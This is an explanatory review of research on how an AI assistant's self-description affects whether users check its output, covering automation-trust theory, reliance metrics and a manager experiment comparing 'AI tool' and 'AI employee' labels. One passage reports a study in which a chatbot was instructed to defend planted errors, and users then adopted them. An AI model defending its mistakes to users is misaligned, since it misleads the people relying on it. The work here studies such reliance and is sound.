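# How an AI assistant's self-description affects whether users rely on it appropriately

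## What self-description and appropriate reliance mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It usually runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. An assistant's self-description is everything it conveys about what it is. Some assistants present themselves as tools, others as colleagues or even friends. Researchers want to know whether these choices change what people do with the output, and in particular whether people still notice when it is wrong.

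Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to summarise a supply contract. The summary is accurate except that it gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90. The assistant might describe itself as "a drafting tool", "your collaborator" or "your companion". The summary, the harm the mistake could do and the owner's access to the contract are the same in all three cases. The label matters if it affects whether the owner checks the summary against the contract.

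### Four parts and several speakers

A self-description has four parts. The role label is the noun used for the AI, such as "tool", "assistant", "teammate", "employee", "collaborator" or "companion". Voice is how the assistant speaks. "I've read your contract and I'm a little worried about clause 9" has a different voice from "Clause 9: notice period, 30 days". A disclosure is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI. Stated limits are what the assistant says about how reliable it is, either in general ("AI summaries can contain errors") or for the current answer ("compare the notice period with clause 9").

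These parts can vary independently. A product labeled a "tool" can chat warmly in the first person, and one labeled a "companion" can attach a precise warning to a single figure. If an experiment changes the label and the voice together, researchers cannot tell which of them had the effect.

It also matters who describes the assistant. The model may describe itself in its output, the product's maker may describe it in an advertisement or in the small print under the chat box, an employer may introduce it to staff as a new colleague, and journalists may describe it in their own terms. Strictly, only descriptions that reach the user as part of the assistant are self-description. A result about one speaker may not hold for another, because a manager's announcement carries the manager's authority, whereas the model can repeat its description at every turn and fit it to the answer it has just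 given. Most of the evidence comes from framing experiments, randomised studies in which the AI's output stays the same and only its description changes. In these studies, the researchers usually provide the description. Makers can also shift expectations without using a role label. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that optimistic messages about test scores can lead users to check less or stop checking.

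### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards the assistant. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as accepting or using the assistant's output. A user who distrusts a summary but forwards it anyway because a meeting starts in five minutes has still relied on it.

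Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting right output.

These definitions don't separate influence from coincidence. If the owner had already skimmed the contract and misread 90 as 30, accepting the summary would count as overreliance although the AI changed nothing. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this sequence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two ratios that can be calculated from the answers. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the right answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often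 people keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies took this approach and ten used the simpler count of accepted and rejected advice, so two papers that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than any of this, and it can be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. The link to actual behaviour is weaker. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged factual claims, and for each claim they could use an AI's verdict or call for more research. Their trust scores correlated with their use of the verdicts at r = 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. (The paper also reports negative correlations within each of its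 three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure and may be a labelling error.) Even a perfect correlation would only have shown how much people followed the AI, not whether they followed it on the right claims.

Self-reported trust and behaviour sometimes diverge. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid money for the chance to use it. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but the bids differed by about a cent, which was not statistically significant. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, complained of the AI's shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. An earlier survey of the field, *Trust, distrust,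 and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), also found several studies in which self-reports and behaviour diverged. None of this research examined how an AI describes itself, but it suggests that a new role label could raise trust scores without leading users to accept more wrong answers.

### Noticing errors and checking for them

Error detection is noticing that an output is wrong. Verification is checking an output against another source, or against one's own work, before using it. People can do either without the other. A reader can notice a date in the wrong century without checking it, and a tired reader can compare two documents and miss the difference.

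People who notice an error do not always reject it, either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot with errors planted in its answers. In one task, which was close to the contract case, the chatbot summarised a science article with eleven facts altered, and the researchers counted how many of the false versions remained in each participant's final text. In another task, a ranking exercise, a small group hesitated, questioned the chatbot about its answer and then adopted it anyway. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, which must have made this more likely.

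Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said always. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, but this would not help the owner of the firm, because a 30-day notice period is ordinary and would not look suspicious. People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it. People seem to check less than they report. *Show me the evidence* cites earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked the links that an AI system gave them.

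Reliance is harder to measure with chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on overreliance and argued that the usual measures suit older systems, which return a single label or number. In a conversation, there is no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the output. A long answer can be mostly right but contain an error, and some questions, such as whether to sign a contract, may have no correct answer to score against. They propose measuring how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final version, whether the user reached the goal, and how often the user checks. A user who accepts nearly everything and rarely checks may be overrelying even with a good score on the standard measures, because the answers may just have happened to be right.

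The review also lists selected causes, including human-like language and expressions of certainty, which correspond roughly to voice and stated limits. The list does not include role labels. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far of how common overreliance on language models is in ordinary use, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures.

### More trust or better judgement

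With two-option questions the accounting is exact. Say the owner asks whether the contract allows termination within 60 days, yes or no. The AI is right with probability p. Users accept right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question lands on the right one, so users' accuracy is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The overreliance rate is b and the underreliance rate is 1 − a. The table starts from users who accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and compares two descriptions that change their behaviour differently.

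| Users' behaviour | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = 0.8, b = 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Both rates rise by 0.1 (a = 0.9, b = 0.7) | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Only b changes (a = 0.8, b = 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Users accept everything (a = b = 1) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If a description raises both a and b by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d(2p − 1), regardless of their starting values. Accuracy therefore rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time. Lowering b while leaving a unchanged never reduces accuracy.

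With the better AI, though, the blanket rise in acceptance increases average accuracy more than the improvement in judgement does, and accepting everything gives the highest accuracy. Someone who compared descriptions by average accuracy, using an AI that is mostly right, would choose the description that leads people to accept advice without thinking. That does harm on tasks where the AI is weak, and the same assistant is strong on some tasks and weak on others. Anthis and colleagues refer to the "jagged frontier", the tendency of current systems to fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. The role label stays the same for all these tasks. A study therefore has to report a and b separately. In *Show me the evidence* they were about 0.73 and 0.36, so those participants could tell right from wrong advice to a fair degree, with the evidence one click away on the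 same screen.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the same distinction into a way of measuring reliance. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's advice exactly as often as they did, but who picks the best occasions. The gap between the participants' performance and that benchmark is "discrimination loss", and the rest of their shortfall comes from relying too much or too little overall. They applied this to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The main benchmark sets a high standard because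 it assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the pattern of outcomes in the sample, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusion.

It is easy to mistake greater willingness to accept an AI's advice for more appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The explanations made people more willing to accept advice, but there was no sign that they made people better at telling which advice to accept.

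### When checking pays

Some errors give no sign of themselves, and the only way to find the wrong notice period is to look at the contract. Looking takes time. It pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Appropriate reliance does not require checking everything. Suppose one summary in twenty contains a serious error, the owner would catch nine in ten of these errors by looking at the contract, and each error takes ten hours to undo. A check then saves 27 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes five. If only one summary in 500 has such an error, the same check saves about a minute, and the owner should skip it.

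*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a formal version, the "verification surplus". It is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it at a given level of effort, times the net value of a correction, minus the cost of the effort. The value is net because the worker must redo the task and may also fail at it. The model also allows the worker and the employer to have different stakes, so a worker who loses little from an error can rationally skip a check that the employer would want.

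Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost if it is missed. The threshold is κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, it is about 0.85%, and a user would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that an assistant's error rate was below it.

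People act on the error rate they believe in. Suppose the true rate is above about 8.5% and a user believes it is ten times lower than it is. In Lijo's example, this user appears to save about 12 minutes per task but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the missed errors are counted. A user who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes. The model assumes a rational worker, and Lijo tested it only on AI reviewers, but experiments with people give it some support. In the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned more money or when the AI's explanation was easier to check.

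A self-description can affect several terms of this inequality. "AI summaries can contain errors" may raise the believed chance of error for every summary alike, which would tend to move a and b together. "Compare the notice period with clause 9" raises it for one line and reduces the effort of checking, provided the model has flagged the right line. "Your companion" contains no information about the error rate, the stakes or the effort of checking, so if that label changes how often the owner opens the folder, it must do so in some other way.

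## What research on trust in automation predicts

A role label can affect how much users check an assistant's work even if it contains nothing about errors, stakes or effort, because people already have beliefs about machines and colleagues. Engineers and psychologists studied those beliefs for decades before chatbots, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and simulations of them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed this research and defined automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That definition covers both autopilots and programs that summarise contracts. But the description of the automation nearly always came from a manual, a trainer or an experimenter, not from the system itself, so anything this research predicts about self-description is an extrapolation.

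*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the choice between "tool" and "colleague" to two proposals from the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described computers and displays as artifacts within a system that a person controls, a view that Ben Shneiderman still defends against talk of "teammates". Licklider and Engelbart were writing about what computers should become, not about how either word affects a user's judgement, which is an empirical question.

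### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the terms the field uses. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly, and "disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

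Misuse and disuse resemble overreliance and underreliance, but they can describe a user's general policy towards an aid as well as their response to a single answer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, defines both terms by outcomes. Disuse means ignoring an aid when relying on it would have brought larger gains or smaller losses. Someone who always follows a very good aid, and so accepts one bad answer, has overrelied on that answer without misusing the aid.

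According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's statements about its limits. In the contract example, one summary in twenty had a serious error, so a warning under every summary would be a false alarm nineteen times out of twenty, and the owner would probably stop reading it. What other people say about a warning can also affect how users respond to it. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.

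A heavy workload can lead people to overrely on automation even without any description of the system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three flight-simulation tasks at once, performing two by hand and monitoring an automated system for the third. The system was correct 87.5% of the time for some participants and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it alternated between those rates every ten minutes. As Dzindolet and colleagues recount, people overrelied on the system when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, and monitored it appropriately when it varied. The overreliance disappeared when monitoring was their only task. A busy user may therefore not check an assistant's work, however the assistant describes itself. An experiment that gives people one task and plenty of time could find a label effect that doesn't occur in an office, or miss one that appears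 only under pressure.

### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See place trust between beliefs about a system and the intention to rely on it. Workload, time pressure and users' confidence in their own ability can then keep them from acting on that intention. A role label would shape beliefs at the start of this sequence, and its effect could weaken at every later step.

Lee and See's "Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (2004) distinguishes three ways trust can match or fail to match a system. Calibration is the match between the overall level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in accuracy produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with highly specific trust might accept an assistant's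 grammar corrections but check the dates it gives.

A role label is the same for every answer, so it can raise or lower trust in general, but it gives someone reading a contract summary no reason to doubt the notice period more than the supplier's name. On this account, "tool" and "teammate" should each move the acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction, without making people better at telling them apart. Narrow labels might be an exception. Lee and See mention an experiment by Nass and Moon in which people thought a television set that delivered only news had better content than a general-purpose set. "Contract summariser" could similarly raise trust in summaries of contracts, whether or not the summaries are accurate.

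People can base trust on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). At first they may know only its purpose. When Muir and Moray (1996) gave operators a written description of what a piece of automation was for, the operators had high trust in its purpose before they had seen much of its behaviour. A role label is a very short description of a system's purpose.

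Labels also sort things into categories. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know something about how engineers train and who regulates them. Lee and See warn that such trust can collapse when the situation is abnormal or the category turns out to be wrong. They apply the point to computers, where users may infer that a program is competent because it follows the etiquette of a competent assistant. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and to evaluate carefully any humanlike feature, such as speech that makes the computer a conversational partner.

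How long would the effect of a label last? Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant in which equipment sometimes failed. Trust fell and recovered gradually, and a time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

T(n) = C + (T₀ − C)·e^(−n/τ)

Here T₀ is the user's initial trust, C is the level of trust that the observed performance justifies, n is the number of tasks so far, and τ is the number of tasks after which about 63% of the initial gap between T₀ and C has closed. Suppose calling the assistant a "teammate" raises T₀ by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and τ is ten tasks. The difference in trust shrinks to about 7 points after ten tasks and 1 point after thirty.

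However, C depends on what the user notices. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and its user catches one error in ten, it will look 99.5% accurate. A label that discourages checking raises C as well as T₀, so its effect may not fade. Lee and See describe similar feedback loops. People monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a system may stop using it and never find out that it has improved.

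Reliance can also stay the same while trust changes. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that participants in the pasteurisation plant study rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure. An early impression could therefore matter more because it starts a habit than because of the attitude itself.

### What people do after they see an error

"Automation bias" is Mosier and Skitka's term for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. In a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. The bias arises because an answer is on the screen, so it should occur however the assistant describes itself.

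Dzindolet and colleagues tested how people rely on an automated aid when looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Participants saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half of the slides contained a soldier. The researchers told them that a computerized "contrast detector" scanned each photograph for signs of a person. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and participants knew the figure. They saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more likely to follow a wrong answer (misuse) than to reject a right one (disuse). This difference did not depend on the detector's reliability. Part of the gap may not come from reliance, because a person can independently misjudge the same slides as the detector.

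The result reversed when participants saw the detector's verdict only after making their own decision. At the end of these studies, participants chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's on ten random trials, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons per correct decision. Even among people who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to automation bias, which could affect decisions only when the verdict came first. The results are hard to compare directly, though, because one study measured answers to individual slides and the other measured a single choice about payment.

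The researchers' description of the adviser affected what people expected of it. In one experiment, they told half of the participants that the advice would come from the contrast detector and the other half that it would come from a previous participant. They told both groups that the adviser was imperfect. When asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials, people predicted an average of 14.19 for the machine and 46.17 for the human, or about 93% and 77% correct. Few role labels are likely to produce a larger difference in stated confidence.

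Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task. In questionnaires, the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The researchers explain this with a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to make no mistakes. A mistake therefore counts more heavily against a machine than against a person, who is expected to make some. If so, an AI assistant that calls itself a "tool" could be trusted most before its first visible error and least afterwards.

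*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested whether information about an automated aid's errors could limit the loss of trust they cause. In three studies, students looked for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

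This counts against the hope that stated limits will make users more careful. The statement "I can misread tables that run across two pages" tells users about a limit, but it also gives them an excuse for any error they later find, because they now expect a failure that would otherwise have alarmed them. Lee and See cite related findings that a small fault with unpredictable consequences reduced trust more than a large constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

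They also cite a more encouraging case, in which pilots who knew that a predictor of aircraft positions was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. The pilots could check the raw data, but in the earlier soldier experiments the slide had vanished before anyone answered. A warning that points to clause 9 is closer to the pilots' case because the owner still has the contract.

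People's reliance on an aid also depends on their confidence in their own ability. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2001 that people compare the aid's apparent reliability with their own, and that making the aid seem more reliable has no effect until it seems more reliable than they are. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation system in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A lawyer and a shopkeeper could therefore react differently to the same label on the same contract summary, because only the shopkeeper thinks the assistant knows more about contracts.

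### Machines and teammates

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are accurate and impartial but lack human intuition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and calling an assistant a "tool" should trigger this one more readily than calling it a "companion." The effect on reliance should depend on the task. An owner who thinks of the assistant as a machine might accept the notice period it gives without checking, but reject its view on whether the supplier will be pleasant to deal with. Accepting the notice period unchecked would be unfortunate, because current systems can get it wrong.

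Another line of research holds that people treat computers much as they treat each other. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can Computers Be Teammates?*, had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. The researchers told some of them, in one sentence of instructions, that they and the computer depended on each other for the result. These people saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and conformed to it more. A shared team identity without the dependence had no such effect, which suggests that calling an assistant a "teammate" may have little effect unless the work is also set up as a joint effort.

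Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, reserve the term "AI teammate" for a system that acts autonomously and works interdependently with people towards a shared goal. A program that waits to be given a contract and then returns a summary hardly fits this definition, even if it is called a teammate.

People judge one another on warmth, which is perceived intent, including friendliness and sincerity, and on competence, which is perceived ability. Earlier findings on which matters more are mixed. People choosing human colleagues tend to prefer a lovable fool to a competent jerk, but in studies of technology adoption, people use what they think is useful. Harris-Watson and colleagues ran two studies of how people respond to AI teammates, using AI characters the researchers had created. In one, participants watched videos and imagined adding one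 of eight AI teammates to a team. In the other, a hidden person played the AI in laboratory teams. Warmth and competence both affected how receptive people were, but competence was particularly important for whether they would use the AI's knowledge. If this pattern holds for assistants, a warm voice should increase how much people like an assistant more than how much of its advice they take.

Liking an automated aid may briefly affect how much people rely on it. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* describes an X-ray screening experiment in which participants received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They underused both. Among those who relied on advice, the ones who liked the automation more than the human shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half,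 neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they took.

Humanlike features might matter most after something has gone wrong. In *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The agents differed in how they looked and behaved, not just in what they were called. Over three experiments, trust in the more humanlike agents was more resistant to breakdown, a quality the researchers call trust resilience. Greater uncertainty strengthened the effect. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

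The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so trust that held up was less well calibrated, unless the error was a passing one. A well-phrased apology might sustain trust as much as a human face does, which would make what an assistant says when it corrects an error more important than how it is labeled at the start.

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that a label alone would have this effect. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people hand over control of a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant. The researchers told some people that the pump would be run by an automatic controller and others that it would be run by another operator, but both groups got the same automatic controller. According to Lee and See, trust developed similarly in both groups and dropped quickly in both when performance declined. This experiment isolates the effect of a description much better than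 *Almost Human* does.

One possible reconciliation is that people respond to the traits they attribute to an agent rather than to its appearance or label. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, and mind attribution is the belief that a system has mental capacities such as intentions or feelings. *The Mind in the Machine* argues that trust in technology depends on such attributions, and criticises earlier studies that changed a robot's appearance without measuring whether people then saw it as more humanlike. The same criticism applies to role labels. If an experiment finds no difference between "tool" and "teammate", participants may have thought of the system as software under either label.

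### Who feels responsible for the result

The pump experiment did find a difference in why people delegated. Trust was more closely related to delegation when the partner was an automatic controller than when it was supposedly human. With the human partner, people also delegated more if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine but share the responsibility when they work with a person. This is an interpretation, since they measured delegation, but it predicts that the owner should be more likely to check the notice period if the assistant calls itself a "tool" than if it calls itself a "teammate", because a teammate would share responsibility for getting it right.

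Mosier and Skitka's account suggests that users will check less under both labels. They proposed that people who work with an automated system feel less responsible for the outcome, just as members of a group put in less effort when others could do the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Dzindolet and colleagues added that the effect should grow when people think the machine is better than they are, because their own effort then seems unnecessary. They drew on an experiment in which Harkins and Petty asked people, alone or in groups of nine, to think of uses for an object. Group members put in less effort than people working alone when the object was a knife, an easy task, but not when it was a detached doorknob, a hard one.

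Applied to assistants, this predicts that how competent an assistant seems matters more than what it calls itself. Users might check a "tool" that seems infallible less than a "teammate" that seems a bit slow. Whatever the assistant calls itself, users might loaf less if it gives them a distinct and difficult part of the work ("only you can tell whether 30 days is acceptable"). Dzindolet and colleagues also expected high stakes to encourage people to rely on themselves, but they conceded that their own experiments, which offered cafeteria coupons as prizes, had not varied the stakes.

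A sense of responsibility can also lead to underreliance. Some participants in the coupon experiments said they had chosen their own decisions because they ought to earn their own reward. Of those whose adviser was supposedly human, 44% gave reasons of this kind, compared with 17% of those who had the contrast detector. An AI that calls itself a "colleague" might therefore make some people uneasy about taking credit for its work. They could then accept fewer of its right answers without checking its wrong ones more closely.

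### Predictions for later experiments

*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a theory of what happens when a person and an AI disagree. It predicts that people who see the AI as an advanced tool will treat the disagreement as technical and go back to the data or the method. People who see it as humanlike may take the disagreement personally, for instance by deciding that the AI is being unsupportive, and then need something more like negotiation to settle it. Suppose the owner vaguely remembers 90 days and the summary gives 30. An owner who sees the AI as a tool would open the contract. One who sees it as a teammate might ask it whether it was sure, and a fluent but mistaken answer could persuade the owner to accept the wrong figure.

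Matthews and colleagues describe their theory as preliminary, partly because humanlike conflict with AI is so new. The theory concerns the user's mental model, which depends on the system's design and the user's disposition. A role label is one small influence on that model. The theory also applies only after a disagreement has come to light, and a figure that looks as ordinary as 30 days may never reveal one.

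The older research thus supports opposite predictions for the same word. "Tool" might encourage checking because the user is responsible for the result, or discourage it because machines have a reputation for exactness. "Teammate" might add social trust, or it might make users doubt the assistant as they would a fallible colleague, which would be consistent with the 46 expected errors. These mechanisms could also cancel out, so an average effect of zero would not refute any of them. To tell them apart, studies need to observe checking directly and continue past the first visible error. In the table, a and b are again the rates at which users accept right and wrong answers.

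| Mechanism | Prediction for "tool" | Prediction for "teammate" or a humanlike voice | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that machines are exact | a and b high at first, then a steep fall after a visible error | a and b lower at first, then a smaller fall | Acceptance before and after the first visible error |
| Social response to computers | Little change | a and b both rise, mainly when the work is a joint effort | The same label with and without a shared goal |
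| Sense of responsibility | More checking | Less checking | How often users open the source |
| Social loafing | Less checking if the AI seems better than the user | The same | Checking by users who rate the AI above or below themselves |
| Warmth and competence | Reliance follows apparent competence | Warmth raises liking more than reliance | Label and voice varied separately |
| Learning from experience | An early effect that fades if users notice errors | The same | Repeated tasks, with and without feedback |

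## An experiment on reviewing work from an "AI tool" or an "AI employee"

In January 2026, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, tested whether managers check a document less carefully when they think an "AI employee" wrote it (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). They gave human-resources and finance managers identical documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. On average, the "AI employee" description had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers found about as many errors in the work attributed to ALEX-3 as in the work attributed to the tool, and were about as likely to ask for a second review.

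The study's better-known result comes from a subgroup of managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this subgroup, those who read about ALEX-3 caught fewer errors, asked for more help and held themselves less responsible. The researchers wrote all the descriptions and ALEX-3 never addressed anyone, so this is evidence about how an employer introduces an AI, not how an AI describes itself.

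### The managers and the task

The team first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives recruited through a professional network. They came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for a research group at MIT. About 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. These are shares of managers, not companies. Of the managers who reported AI agents on these charts, 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of the others.

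It is less clear what the listings mean in practice. Managers at these firms were more likely to say that their organisation presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also more likely to say that it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Their employers may simply talk about AI more, or some of these managers may tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

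About a week later, 857 of the managers did the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, and could highlight passages, flag errors and add comments. The human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and the finance managers reviewed budget documents.

The researchers scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The formula is

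F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, precision is 8/12, recall is 8/20 and F1 is 0.50. Flagging everything would give perfect recall but not a good F1 score, because precision would be poor. Managers in the tool group averaged 0.70 for precision and 0.41 for recall, which means they missed about three errors in five.

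After the review, managers decided whether to ask someone else to check the documents. When a request carried no penalty, 97% of the tool group made one, which is a poor measure of their judgement, so the researchers repeated the question with a reward at stake. Managers who requested a check gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't request one kept the tickets they had. A request therefore raised a manager's expected number of tickets only if they were more likely than not to have caught fewer than half the errors. Under these terms, 46% of the tool group requested a check.

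Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leadership and anyone else. The tool group gave themselves an average of 59 points and the AI 14.

### The average effect

The table gives the results as percentages or points out of 100. Its last three columns show the estimated changes when the work was described as coming from an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool".

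| Outcome | Tool group, all managers | Change, all managers | Change, firms without AI on the chart | Change, firms with AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 48 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requests for review, with tickets at stake | 46 | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14 | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

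The average result for error detection is fairly precise, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3. This interval allows for a small harmful effect across managers of this kind but rules out a large one. The estimate for review requests is less precise, with an interval from about −6 to +11 points.

The descriptions changed some of the managers' opinions, so inattention doesn't explain why error detection stayed about the same. Managers who read about the human Alex assigned 12 more points of accountability to their team than the tool group did, and were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend giving an assistant like theirs some authority to decide alone. The ALEX-3 description also made managers 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee.

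However, some participants misidentified who had drafted the documents, which slightly weakened the contrast between the groups. When the researchers asked, only 76% of the tool group answered correctly, 13 percentage points lower than in the ALEX-3 group.

### The managers whose firms list AI agents

Wiles and colleagues argue that the word "employee" changes behaviour only where people find it credible. Managers may dismiss "AI employee" as marketing if their firm has never given software a job title, but the term describes something they already know if the firm has agents on its organisational chart. Among managers at firms with agents on the chart, F1 fell by about 7 points from a tool average of 44 (a 16% decrease), and requests for review rose by 22 percentage points from 50% (a 44% increase).

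These percentages are based on few people. The paper does not give the size of the subgroup in the experiment, but if 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, there were about 187, or roughly 60 for each description. The rise in requests for review would then be 13 or 14 managers. The F1 result is based on even fewer people, because only 713 of the 813 managers had a score.

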